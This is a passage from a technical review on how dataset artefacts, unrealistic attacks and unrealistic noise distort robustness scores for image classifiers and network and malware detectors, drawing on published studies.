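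A better proof could not tighten Sehwag and colleagues' bound, because for any classifier they construct a second distribution that meets it exactly, by moving each sample part of the way towards its nearest error. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of how harmful such a shift can be. It reports a search for the most damaging changes to the pictures given to a CIFAR-10 network that Sehwag and colleagues had trained. When no pixel could change by more than 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, the strongest attack left an accuracy of 55.5%. When only the average change per picture was limited to 8/255, so that some pictures could change more and others not at all, accuracy fell to 12.9%. Ordinary differences between datasets are not designed to do harm, so they will usually reduce accuracy less than this.

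Robustness learned from synthetic pictures can carry over to real ones. Sehwag and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a million pictures from each of seven image generators and attacked it on real CIFAR-10 photographs. Robust accuracy ranged from 32.4% to 53.1%, depending on the generator. A network trained on the 50,000 real pictures reached 48.7%, so the best synthetic data did better, though with twenty times as many pictures. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, found that robustness also carried over to kinds of image absent from training. In both studies, a common measure of visual similarity poorly predicted how much robustness would carry over, so a tester can't rely on synthetic data just because they look right.

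### Same pictures, different pixel values

Robust accuracy can change even when the dataset gains or loses no cue. An early demonstration came from Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*. They altered the pixel values of standard image collections without changing what the pictures showed. For CIFAR-10, they pushed each pixel value x towards pure black or white:

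x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At level p = 2 the image is unchanged. Higher levels increase the contrast, and lower levels pull every pixel towards the middle of its range. The handwritten digits in MNIST are already nearly black and white, so their edges were blurred instead.

They trained two networks from scratch on each version, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked copies of its training inputs. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 in CIFAR-10 and up to 0.3 in MNIST.

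| Version of the dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, level 1 (less contrast) | 93.8% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, level 8 | 93.3% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9% | 79.4% |
| MNIST, pure black and white | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, strongest blur | 99.0% | 83.1% |

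Between the original CIFAR-10 and level 16, clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points and robust accuracy rose by 36. Ding and colleagues retrained the networks each time, so the difference reflects a change in the robustness that training could reach, not a model failing on unfamiliar data.

Part of the reason may be that the same budget has a different effect after the pixel values change. A change of 8/255 (about 0.03) can push a pixel at 0.51 from the bright side of the middle to the dark side. At level 16 the same pixel sits at about 0.81, too far from the middle for that change to push it across. Ding and colleagues tested two other explanations. The first was that pixels at the edge of the scale leave the attacker less room, but letting the attack go past the edge made almost no difference. The second was that classes lie further apart in high-contrast pictures, but versions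 of MNIST with equal distances between classes still differed in robustness by several points. They did not find a full explanation.

The attacks of 2019 were weaker than later ones, so some of these robust accuracies are probably too high. That is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because Ding and colleagues also found it on MNIST with a training method that mathematically guarantees a maximum error under every allowed change. That maximum was 3.0% on the black-and-white digits and 37.7% on the originals.

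A dataset can also be harder to classify yet easier to defend. On photographs of clothing, ordinary training reached a clean accuracy of 92.7% and adversarial training reached a robust accuracy of 65.3%. After software reduced the same photographs to outlines, clean accuracy fell to 88.3%, but robust accuracy rose to 86.6%. A script that produces crisp, nearly two-valued features could inflate a defence's measured robustness in the same way, even if the task looks difficult.

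In theory, this effect has no limit. Suppose that inputs spread evenly over a cube, with d coordinates between 0 and 1, that a classifier labels them all correctly without an attack, and that the attacker may move each coordinate by up to ε. If the label depends on whether one particular coordinate exceeds ½, the attack works only on inputs where that coordinate is within ε of ½, a share of 2ε. If the label depends on whether the average of all the coordinates exceeds ½, Ding and colleagues show that the attack works on a share of at least 1 − 1/(4dε²). In high dimensions the average is almost always very close to ½, so a small change to every coordinate is enough to move it past ½. With ε = 0.1 and d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, the attack succeeds on 20% of inputs in the first case and over 99% in the second. Real pictures do not fill a cube evenly, however, and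 random quantum states are an unrealistic test distribution for a similar reason.

### Adversarial training and cues

Whether adversarial training weakens a model's reliance on artefacts depends on how strong the artefacts are and how the test limits the attacker.

Moayeri and colleagues analysed a linear model that predicts a number y from features x with weights θ. Only some features influence y, and the others are merely correlated with those. Without an attack, the best model ignores the merely correlated features. With an attack, the worst squared error for an input is

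(|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖)²

and the form of ‖θ‖ depends on the budget. If the budget limits the total change to an input (the square root of the summed squares), then ‖θ‖ is the square root of the summed squared weights. A model can make this smaller by spreading its weights over more features, so it gains by using the correlated ones too. The attacker then has to divide the budget among them. If the budget limits each feature separately, ‖θ‖ is the sum of the absolute weights, and spreading them brings no such gain unless the correlated features vary on a larger scale than the real ones.

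They found a similar pattern in 20 adversarially trained image classifiers. They pasted objects onto new backgrounds and measured how much accuracy fell when the backgrounds no longer matched the class. Accuracy fell more than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten models trained against attacks with a limit on the total change to an image, and for five of the ten trained against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its starting value, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network. Tests with blur and random noise, which leave the background in place, did not reveal this weakness.

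In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (January 2026), Wang, Pan and Wang worked out when adversarial training worsens reliance on a cue and when it helps. Their data have a real feature that always agrees with the label and a cue that agrees with it with probability ζ. Each feature forms two Gaussian clusters, and its separability is the distance between them relative to their spread. They split adversarial training into two stages because the model and the attacks ordinarily change together, which makes the process hard to analyse. They train a classifier on clean data, use it to attack the training set once, and train a second classifier on the result. They then test the second classifier on data where the cue agrees with the label only half the time.

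The worked example is the special case where the artefact always agrees with the label in training (ζ = 1). The clean classifier gives the real feature a weight of 1 and the artefact a weight of 5. The attack on this classifier moves every training sample by 0.5 in each feature, which shrinks the class means from ±(1, 5) to ±(0.5, 4.5). This removes half of the real feature's signal but only a tenth of the artefact's, so adversarial training nearly doubles the artefact's relative weight, from 5 to 9 times that of the real feature. Robust accuracy on the synthetic data rises slightly. In use, where the artefact is uninformative, clean accuracy falls from 57.8% to 54.4% and robust accuracy from 34.7% to 32.9%.

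If the two means were exchanged, so that the real feature was the strong one, the artefact's relative weight would fall from 1/5 to 1/9. Wang and colleagues find the same dependence more generally. When the cue is highly reliable in training and easier to separate than the real feature, attacks of either kind make the second classifier worse on the balanced test. Under a limit per feature, training on attacked data can improve it if the cue is only moderately reliable or the real feature is easier to separate. They find no consistent improvement under a limit on total change.

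Their experiments with ordinary adversarial training, which generates new adversarial examples at every step, gave similar results. But they used only two-dimensional synthetic data and linear classifiers, and separability is hard to measure in real data. The analysis is therefore better at explaining why a defence might backfire than at predicting whether a particular one will. Synthetic security data is exposed to this danger because the cues that scripts introduce are often both reliable and easy to separate.

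### When a ranking reverses

A researcher who only wants to choose between two defences might accept wrong scores as long as the order is right. Benchmarks are often used this way. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), for example, aimed to identify the most promising defences by testing them all with the same standard attacks.

This view is well supported for clean accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that models that were more accurate on familiar data were usually more accurate on new data too, across photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures. The link was weaker for some artificial changes to the images.

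*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports eight correlations between models' robustness to artificial corruptions and attacks and their robustness to natural changes in the data. The correlations range from −0.26 to 0.61, and most are weak. The size of a change can also affect how models rank. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which gradually makes photographs look more like paintings, one type of network performs better than its rivals when the change is small but worse when it is large.

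In the worked example, the classifier with weights 1 and 5 beats the one that ignores the artefact by more than 30 percentage points of robust accuracy on the synthetic data, but loses to it by about 34 points in use. Let s be the mean of the artefact in use, where s = 5 is its full strength and s = 0 makes it useless. The classifier that relies on the artefact has a robust accuracy of Φ((5s − 2)/√26), while the other stays at Φ(0.5). The two are equal at s ≈ 0.91, so the ranking reverses only after the artefact has lost about 82% of its strength.

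A ranking is most at risk when the models rely on an artefact to different degrees and the artefact largely disappears in deployment. If both models rely on it equally, their scores may fall together and the order may hold. Under the transfer bound, each model's average robustness can change by at most W, so a lead of more than 2W cannot reverse. In the example, the lead is 4.33 − 1.08 = 3.25 and 2W is 10, so the bound does not rule out a reversal.

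The choice of measure can also change which network ranks as more robust, even on a single dataset. Le and colleagues found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which one network had the lower worst-case error rate and the other had the lower worst-case value of the usual training loss. Anyone comparing defences should therefore rank them by errors under attack rather than by the loss.

Model rankings can also reverse on security data. In Roy and Minu's experiment, the neural network did better than the linear model without timestamps but worse with them, although chance may explain part of the change.

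## Attacks that are too easy or impossible outside the dataset

A robustness score depends on the data and on what the test allows the attacker to change. Synthetic datasets can distort the score in two ways. Some attacks are too easy because they only have to remove an artefact of the dataset. For example, if scripted attacks have one time-to-live value and harmless traffic has another, an attacker can get past the detector by copying the harmless value, without hiding anything about the attack itself. Other attacks are impossible outside the dataset because they give the model numbers that no working input could produce, such as a flow whose average packet is larger than its largest packet.

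### Feature space and problem space

In most detectors, software first condenses each packet or program into a list of numbers, and the model receives only that list. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of possible lists the feature space and the set of real objects the problem space. For a real object z, the model's input is x = φ(z), where φ is the software that converts the object into a list. A feature-space attack adds a change δ directly to x, while a problem-space attack applies a series of edits T to z, so the model's input becomes φ(T(z)).

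The distinction hardly matters for images, since almost any list of pixel values is a picture. But *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that there is generally no way to reconstruct a malware program from its features. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes this difficulty for Android detectors that record a 1 if an app has a certain permission or function call and a 0 if it doesn't. Changing a 0 to a 1 means adding real code, and changing a 1 to a 0 may mean removing code that the malware needs.

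Pierazzi and colleagues argue that anyone who designs a realistic attack should specify four conditions:

- Available transformations: the edits the attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics: what the object must still do afterwards. The designer has to check this with tests, because no general method can decide whether two programs behave identically.
- Plausibility: whether the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
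- Robustness to preprocessing: the automatic clean-up that the attack must survive, such as a filter that strips out unused code.

The preprocessing condition also helps expose attacks that are too easy. Pierazzi and colleagues mention an attack on a malicious PDF detector that revealed the detector's heavy reliance on the presence of font objects, a cue that wrongly separated the classes. They consider an attack stronger if it does not depend on such features, since these are usually the first to change when someone improves the model.

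Meeting the conditions usually changes more features than the attacker wanted. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra changes side-effect features, written η, so that the model reads

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Suppose a detector adds up a weight for each feature and flags any program with a score above 0. A malicious program scores 1.0, and a certain function call has a weight of −1.5. In feature space, adding the call lowers the score to −0.5, and the program evades detection. But in a working program, the call needs a library and a permission, which have weights of 0.4 and 0.3. They raise the score to 0.2, so the detector still flags the program. With other weights, the added library and permission could have helped the attacker.

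Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack on an object can exist only if a feature-space attack on it also exists, provided that the feature-space rules allow everything a real attacker could do. The reverse holds only if the attacker can produce every feature change the rules allow. For this reason, *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on attacks against detectors for industrial networks, concludes that success rates in feature space systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve. But the feature-space rules can also be too strict. A small perturbation budget may exclude edits that are large in feature space but easy to make in a real program, so the test can underestimate the attacker.

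### Attacks that produce working programs and traffic

Realistic attacks can still succeed. Pierazzi and colleagues cut working pieces of code out of harmless Android apps and transplanted them into malicious ones, choosing code with features the detector associates with harmless apps. They only added code, so the malicious functions stayed intact. With a collection of 170,000 apps and full knowledge of the detector, they evaded both DREBIN, a linear detector, and a version hardened against evasion. Modifying each app took a few minutes on average.

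Newer work has extended this to other kinds of detector. *Tarallo* (2025) attacks detectors that watch which system functions a program calls as it runs. The best sequence of calls in feature space may include functions that the malware never imported, and a program doesn't always behave the same way twice, but these obstacles reduced the attack's success only somewhat. For network traffic, *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an attack by Han and others that changes the timing of malicious packets and injects extra ones. The attacker has to know how the detector computes its features, but doesn't need to know the model. Flood (2025), in *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, uses software for proving properties of neural networks to find inputs that break a detector, and turns them into realisable traffic.

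Many studies still work in feature space because it takes much less work, and they can do so without overclaiming. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri et al., 2026) alters flow features from CIC-IDS2017 without checking whether a network protocol would permit the result. It treats a successful attack as a weakness of the model, not as evidence that the altered traffic could exist.

### AJSMA against a trivial attack

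Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, set out to avoid impossible attacks on intrusion detectors. Their method, AJSMA, is designed to change as few features as possible. At each step it calculates how a small change to each feature would affect the network's output for every class. It then makes the change that most favours the target class, here harmless traffic, and repeats until the network classifies the traffic as harmless or the attack reaches its limit on changed features.

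AJSMA also checks each change against the flow's protocol. It treats a feature as compatible with a protocol if at least one training flow has both. If AJSMA chooses a service that runs only over TCP for a flow that uses UDP, it switches the flow to TCP and sets every feature incompatible with TCP to zero. The resulting flow is consistent with its protocol, but AJSMA doesn't check that the attack in the flow would still work. For example, an exploit for a server that listens only on TCP would fail over UDP.

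Sheatsley and colleagues reported success rates above 95%. In one of their runs on NSL-KDD, a dataset descended from the DARPA data, AJSMA changed about 4 of 123 features per flow. Nearly every altered flow had its service set to IRC, a chat system, and its count of file accesses raised. Sheatsley and colleagues found that flows with those values in NSL-KDD are overwhelmingly harmless. The detector was also weak, passing 2,532 of 6,416 attacks (39%) as harmless before AJSMA changed anything. The success rate covers only the remaining 3,884.

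Flood and colleagues examined UNSW-NB15, the other intrusion dataset in that study, and wrote a trivial attack that exploits its protocol and time-to-live cue. The attack relabels every attack flow as UDP, adjusts the round-trip time to match, and replaces the time-to-live values with those of harmless traffic. Unlike AJSMA, it needs no access to the model's gradients or parameters.

| Success rate on UNSW-NB15 | Network used to design the attack | Other neural networks | Decision trees |
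|---|---|---|---|
| AJSMA | 100% | 79.0% | 16.6% |
| Trivial attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The procedures differ slightly, because Sheatsley and colleagues count a transferred attack only if it first fooled the network that produced it, and the trivial attack has no such network. This is unlikely to explain the gap between 16.6% and 100%. AJSMA follows the gradients of one network and stops as soon as that network misclassifies the input, so a decision tree that relies on other features may still classify it correctly. The trivial attack removes a cue that all the models had probably learned.

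This makes UNSW-NB15 useless for comparing attacks. No attack can beat one that always succeeds, and an attack that scores lower may only have changed different features. Flood and colleagues accept that AJSMA may still be the better attack in general. On data without such a cue, the trivial attack would have nothing to remove, while AJSMA could still search for other weaknesses.

The trivial attack is partly impossible on a real network. Sheatsley and colleagues give round-trip time as an example of a feature that attackers may not control. UNSW-NB15 also records time-to-live in both directions, but an attacker can set it only on outgoing packets, not on the victim's replies. The rules of the AJSMA test still allow changes to all these features. The 100% result therefore shows how easily detectors trained on this dataset can be defeated under those rules, but it is not evidence of a threat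 to a real network.

### The drift detector CADE

CADE, the detector whose developers had left in the time of each flow, shows how an artefact can matter in some cases but not others. In each test it learned from harmless traffic and two kinds of attack, then had to flag a third kind as unfamiliar. Flood and colleagues' full results on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, as F1 scores, separate the effect of the time from the effect of errors in the data:

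| Unfamiliar attack | Original data, with time | Corrected data, with time | Original data, without time | Corrected data, without time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Web-server flood | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

On the corrected data, CADE recognised infiltration and one other attack almost perfectly, with or without the time. It did poorly on infiltration only when the data was faulty and the time was missing. Flood and colleagues write that performance degraded severely in every setting except the original one, but that is true only of password guessing.

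An attacker could remove the time cue by attacking at another hour. The re-test does not measure how well that would work, because Flood and colleagues removed the time from both the training and test data. A detector that had learned to rely on the time might do even worse if an attack came at an unexpected hour. Flood and colleagues also point out that time can be a legitimate feature where traffic follows a regular daily pattern.

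AJSMA and CADE are two of only four papers that they re-examined in this depth. All four had problems, but in a 2025 thesis Flood calls this evidence circumstantial and the sample too small to be rigorous.

### Training on unrealistic attacks

A defender may not need realistic attacks if training on unrealistic ones protects the model equally well. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this for text, botnet traffic and Windows malware in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. Using unrealistic attacks could save a lot of time, since the realistic ones took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to produce each example. In each domain, they trained one model on unrealistic attacks and another on realistic ones, then measured accuracy under a realistic attack.

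| Task | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Text: offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Text: news topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet: Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

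For text, the unrealistic attack swaps letters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", and the realistic one replaces words with synonyms. A spelling checker filtered out 87.4% of the successful letter swaps but only 7.3% of the synonym attacks. Training on letter swaps helped a little against synonym attacks, but even with four times as many examples it did not match training on synonym attacks directly. Training on one synonym attack also protected the model against a different one.

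For botnets, the unrealistic attack was projected gradient descent. None of its examples satisfied the known rules of the data, such as the rule that total bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. The realistic attack, FENCE, adjusts related features together so that such rules hold. Training on examples from either attack raised accuracy under FENCE to 100%. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that both attacks pushed the flows in similar directions and made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443.

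The perfect scores for botnets should be read with some caution. FENCE works in feature space, although it is designed to produce output that real traffic could match. The data come from CTU-13, where Flood and colleagues found that a single feature could identify several of the Rbot classes perfectly. If one feature dominates, two very different attacks may well converge on it, and protection might not carry over to more varied traffic. The test also attacked only botnet flows, so a model that labelled everything a botnet would score 100%. The Rbot detector had an AUC of only 0.64 on unaltered data, so it may not be useful even if it is robust.

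For malware, the realistic attack, AIMED, edits the program file itself and runs it in an isolated machine to check that it still works. Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained the detector on 1,500 examples from each attack. Retraining on examples from projected gradient descent raised the detector's score by about half a percentage point. A slower feature-space attack, MoEvA2, satisfied all the rules they had written down, yet the detector trained on it scored 75.8%, slightly below the original. Raising the number of unrealistic examples to 6,000 made no difference. Satisfying a list of known rules is evidently not enough to make an attack resemble a real one.

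Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by comparing the direction and size of the changes. The cosine similarity between realistic and unrealistic changes was between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnets and around 0.9 for text, but only 0.39 for malware. They measure size relative to the distance from the original input to the nearest correctly classified example of the attacker's target class. The unrealistic malware attacks moved inputs about 0.02 times that distance, while AIMED moved them 42 times that distance on average, though a few extreme cases probably inflate AIMED's figure.

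This explains the failure on malware well. It explains less well why botnet detectors gained full protection and text classifiers only partial protection, since the directions were about equally similar. For text, Dyrmishi and colleagues add that the letter swaps occupied a smaller region of the model's internal representation than the synonym attacks did. They studied one model per task. The malware comparison is also complicated because the detector was a random forest, which has no gradients, so they generated the gradient attacks on a separate neural network.

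Even the synonym attacks may be less realistic than they look. *Enhancing Machine Learning Security* (Dyrmishi, 2024) reports a study in which 378 people judged more than 3,000 texts, some original and some altered by nine attacks that replace words. The participants assigned 28% of the altered texts to a different class from the original and recognised 60% as altered by a computer. If an edit turns a positive film review into a negative one, a model that changes its answer is right, but the test counts it as a mistake. People also disagree about some unaltered texts, so the attacks probably don't account for the whole 28%.

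### Which way the score is wrong

An artefact in a dataset can make a defence look too strong or too weak, depending largely on whether the attacker in the test is allowed to change it. In the earlier example with one real feature and one artefact, the classifier is almost always right on synthetic data if the artefact is fixed, and almost never right if the attacker can set it freely.

If the attack cannot change the artefact, the model keeps its cue throughout the attack and its score is too high. This can happen even when the restriction seems realistic. A careful tester may exclude the size of a web server's reply from the features that the attack can change, because the server writes the reply. But the attacker can change the size by requesting a different page, which would be enough to remove the reply-size cue in CIC-IDS2017. Restricting individual features excludes this change, but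 an attack that generates real traffic could include it.

If the test lets the attacker change the artefact, any model that relies on the artefact may fail. If a real attacker could make the same change, the low score reflects a real weakness in that trained model. The score can still underrate the defence as a method, because the same training procedure might produce a secure model from data without the artefact. If a real attacker could not make the change, the score is too low even for the trained model.

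The same test can overstate an attack in one way and understate it in another. In the malware experiment, projected gradient descent made changes that broke the rules for valid programs, but those changes were also too small to resemble the ones AIMED made to working programs. There is no reason to expect such errors to cancel out. A tester who suspects an artefact in a feature can at least run the attack once with that feature fixed and once with the attack free to change it, and report both scores.

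## Noise that differs from noise in use

Random variation can distort a security score even when no cue separates the classes. Let n be the random part of a record, such as the error in a pixel value, the extra delay of a packet, or a change from a correct label to a wrong one. For an input x with label y, the noise follows a distribution Q(n | x, y) in the dataset and P(n | x, y) in use. The noise in a dataset is unrealistic if these distributions differ enough to change the score. They can differ in the size and shape of the noise, in how it depends on the input or label, and in how the noise in one feature or at one time depends on the noise in others.

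The size of the noise has the simplest effect. In the worked example with one real feature and one artefact, the classifier that ignores the artefact has a robust accuracy of 69.1%. If the script that makes the test data halves the real feature's standard deviation, robust accuracy rises to Φ(1), or 84.1%, even though the classifier and the attack are the same.

The shape of the noise distribution matters because distributions with the same standard deviation can produce extreme values at very different rates. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 exceeds 0.5 in magnitude less than once in a million draws. Noise that is usually zero but jumps to +1 or −1 in 1% of draws has the same standard deviation but exceeds 0.5 in magnitude once in a hundred draws.

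How much noise cancels out depends on whether the errors in different features are independent. If a model averages 100 features with independent noise of standard deviation 1, the noise in the average has standard deviation 0.1, but if all 100 features share the same error, averaging does not reduce it. Noise can also depend on the input, as when people mislabel blurred pictures more often than sharp ones. Noise that differs between classes only because of how the data were made is also a hidden bias.

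The extreme case is synthetic data with little or no noise. In *PuckTrick*, Agostini, Maurino and Spahiu (2025) note that generated tables often lack the missing values, outliers and wrong labels found in real records. Their software adds such errors at a chosen rate. On financial data, models trained on the contaminated synthetic tables did better than models trained on clean ones. That result concerns training, so it doesn't show how much clean test data inflate a score. Choosing a rate also sets only the amount of noise, and randomly reassigned labels may still look nothing like real mistakes.

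### Random noise and worst-case changes

A model that survives random noise may still fail against a much smaller attack. A linear classifier shows why. It multiplies each of d features by a weight, adds up the results and decides by the sign of the total. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, and measure the total size of a change as the square root of the summed squares. With ‖w‖ as the total size of the weights,

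- total size of the noise ≈ σ√d
- typical change in the score from the noise = σ‖w‖
- change in the score from an attack of the same total size = σ√d · ‖w‖

The random changes mostly cancel, while the attacker changes every feature in the direction that moves the score toward an error. The attack therefore moves the score √d times as far, where d is the number of features. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the factor is about 55. If an error requires moving the score three times as far as noise typically moves it, noise causes one about once in 740 tries, but an attacker can cause one with a change that is 5% of the noise's total size.

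The gap is smaller for network flows, which have far fewer features. With the 82 features in Zaro's data, the gap is a factor of about 9. If the attacker can change only 42 of them and the weights are all equal, it drops to about 6.5.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reported that a linear classifier with 2,500 features was at least 15 times more robust to random noise than to adversarial changes. This figure is below √2,500 = 50 partly because the calculation allowed for noise that succeeds only 1% of the time. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the √d relation, where d is the number of features, to nonlinear classifiers, provided that the boundary between classes is nearly flat around the input. They also found that an attacker who can search only a random subset of m independent directions needs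 a change about √(d/m) times as large as an unrestricted attacker does. With access to 1% of the directions, the attacker needs a change only about ten times as large.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that noise and attacks are nevertheless closely connected. If a linear classifier gets a share μ of noisy copies of an image wrong, the distance from the image to its nearest error is

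distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. For a 32 by 32 colour image, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. Ford and colleagues checked this on neural networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. For each image they found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. Most images came close to the linear prediction, so the nearby adversarial examples were about what the errors in noise implied.

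They also tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have raised doubts about them. However, one adversarially trained network for handwritten digits became more robust to small attacks without getting better at handling noise, so the two don't always improve together.

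Errors under noise are good evidence that attacks exist, but finding no errors is only weak evidence that they don't. If a tester tries 1,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.1 and sees no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, a linear classifier's nearest error could be as close as 0.27. A million copies without a mistake would raise that minimum distance to about 0.45, but an attacker who may change each pixel by 8/255 can make a total change of up to 1.74. Adding noise to the model itself doesn't replace an attack test either. *Quantum Support Vector Regression for Robust Anomaly Detection* (Tscharke, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulated hardware noise did not clearly improve a quantum anomaly detector's robustness.

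### Camera noise

Researchers still commonly test image models with noise from simple formulas. *ConwayNet* (2026), a recent example, takes three kinds from a standard benchmark and applies them to pixel values x between 0 and 1:

- Gaussian noise adds a random error with variance c² at every brightness.
- Shot noise imitates the counting of light particles. Its variance is x/c, so it grows with brightness.
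- Impulse noise turns a random share c of the values fully dark or fully bright.

At the mildest settings, the standard deviation of Gaussian noise is 0.08 everywhere, while that of shot noise is about 0.04 at a brightness of 0.1 and 0.11 at a brightness of 0.7. A defence that estimates the noise-free picture and flags any pixel more than 0.16 away from it would flag about 5% of mid-range pixels under Gaussian noise. Under shot noise, it would flag about 14% of the brighter pixels and fewer than 0.1% of the dark ones. A tester who used only Gaussian noise would underestimate the false alarms in bright areas and miss how much an attacker could change dark areas without being flagged.

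All three formulas treat each pixel value independently. Real cameras fill in colours from neighbouring sensor cells and usually compress the result, so errors in nearby pixels are related. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026) nonetheless presents Gaussian and impulse noise as covering artefacts that real cameras often produce.

Ford and colleagues found by accident how much this dependence can matter. The public version of the benchmark stores its noisy ImageNet pictures as JPEG files, which look almost the same to people as the uncompressed pictures. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, a network trained on Gaussian noise classified 57% of pictures correctly when the noise was fresh, but only 10% when the noisy pictures had been saved as JPEGs. Averaged over all five noise strengths, training on noise raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% on fresh noise,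 but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the saved files.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* tested whether robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural ones, using 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. More accurate models tend to do better on new pictures, so it measured how far each model's accuracy on new pictures exceeded what its accuracy on the standard test set predicted. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, this extra robustness had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. Some single corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted it better than the average across corruptions did, but training on them did not produce much extra robustness.

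Those models date from 2020 or earlier. The new test set also differed in how people had collected the pictures, not specifically in camera noise. The result is a reason not to treat artificial corruptions as a general measure of robustness, but it provides little evidence about whether Gaussian noise can stand in for sensor noise.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They took models that label every pixel of a street scene, trained them on ordinary scenes, and compared their performance under 15 artificial corruptions with their performance on real photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog. The overall correlation was 0.759. For particular conditions it varied widely:

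| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to what it measures. The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw performance, and a generally better model will tend to do well on both sets of pictures. The 2020 comparison removed the effect of general model quality. The 2025 result gives some support for using artificial noise to pick the best model for bad weather, but it doesn't show that a technique that helps against artificial noise will help on the road.

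Newer datasets avoid the problem by varying the camera's settings. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, which has 202,000 photographs taken under varied light, shutter speed, aperture and ISO (the sensor's sensitivity setting). *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) added a second dataset of 192,000 photographs, taken with 27 combinations of manual settings. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the first dataset contains photographs of pictures on a monitor, taken with the room lights on or off, while the second contains photographs of prints under six kinds of lighting. A tester could start attacks from these photographs to measure robustness on pictures with real sensor noise.

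### Wrong labels and poisoning defences

In the simplest model of label noise, a script replaces labels with random wrong ones at a fixed rate. A more detailed model uses a table of confusion rates, so that trucks are mislabeled as cars more often than as frogs. In both models, the chance of an error does not depend on the individual picture, although people are more likely to mislabel a blurred truck than a sharp one.

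Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) compared randomly flipped labels with labelling errors from the web in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*. They collected images through image search, had three to five people check each of 212,588 images, and built training sets with ten error rates from 0% to 80%. For the web version, they replaced correctly labelled images with wrongly labelled search results. Networks trained from scratch to recognise car models averaged 77.7% accuracy with web errors and 53.8% with random flips. On a set of everyday objects, the averages were 64.9% and 58.3%.

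Web errors did less harm than random flips, but correction methods also helped less with them. With half the labels wrong on the everyday objects, Jiang and colleagues' own method improved accuracy by 16.3 percentage points for random flips and 2.4 for web errors. They concluded that real errors are harder to overcome. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) also reports smaller gains on real errors, but offers a different explanation, that real errors tend to involve borderline cases, which do less damage and so leave less to repair. A small gain on real errors therefore doesn't by itself show that a method has failed.

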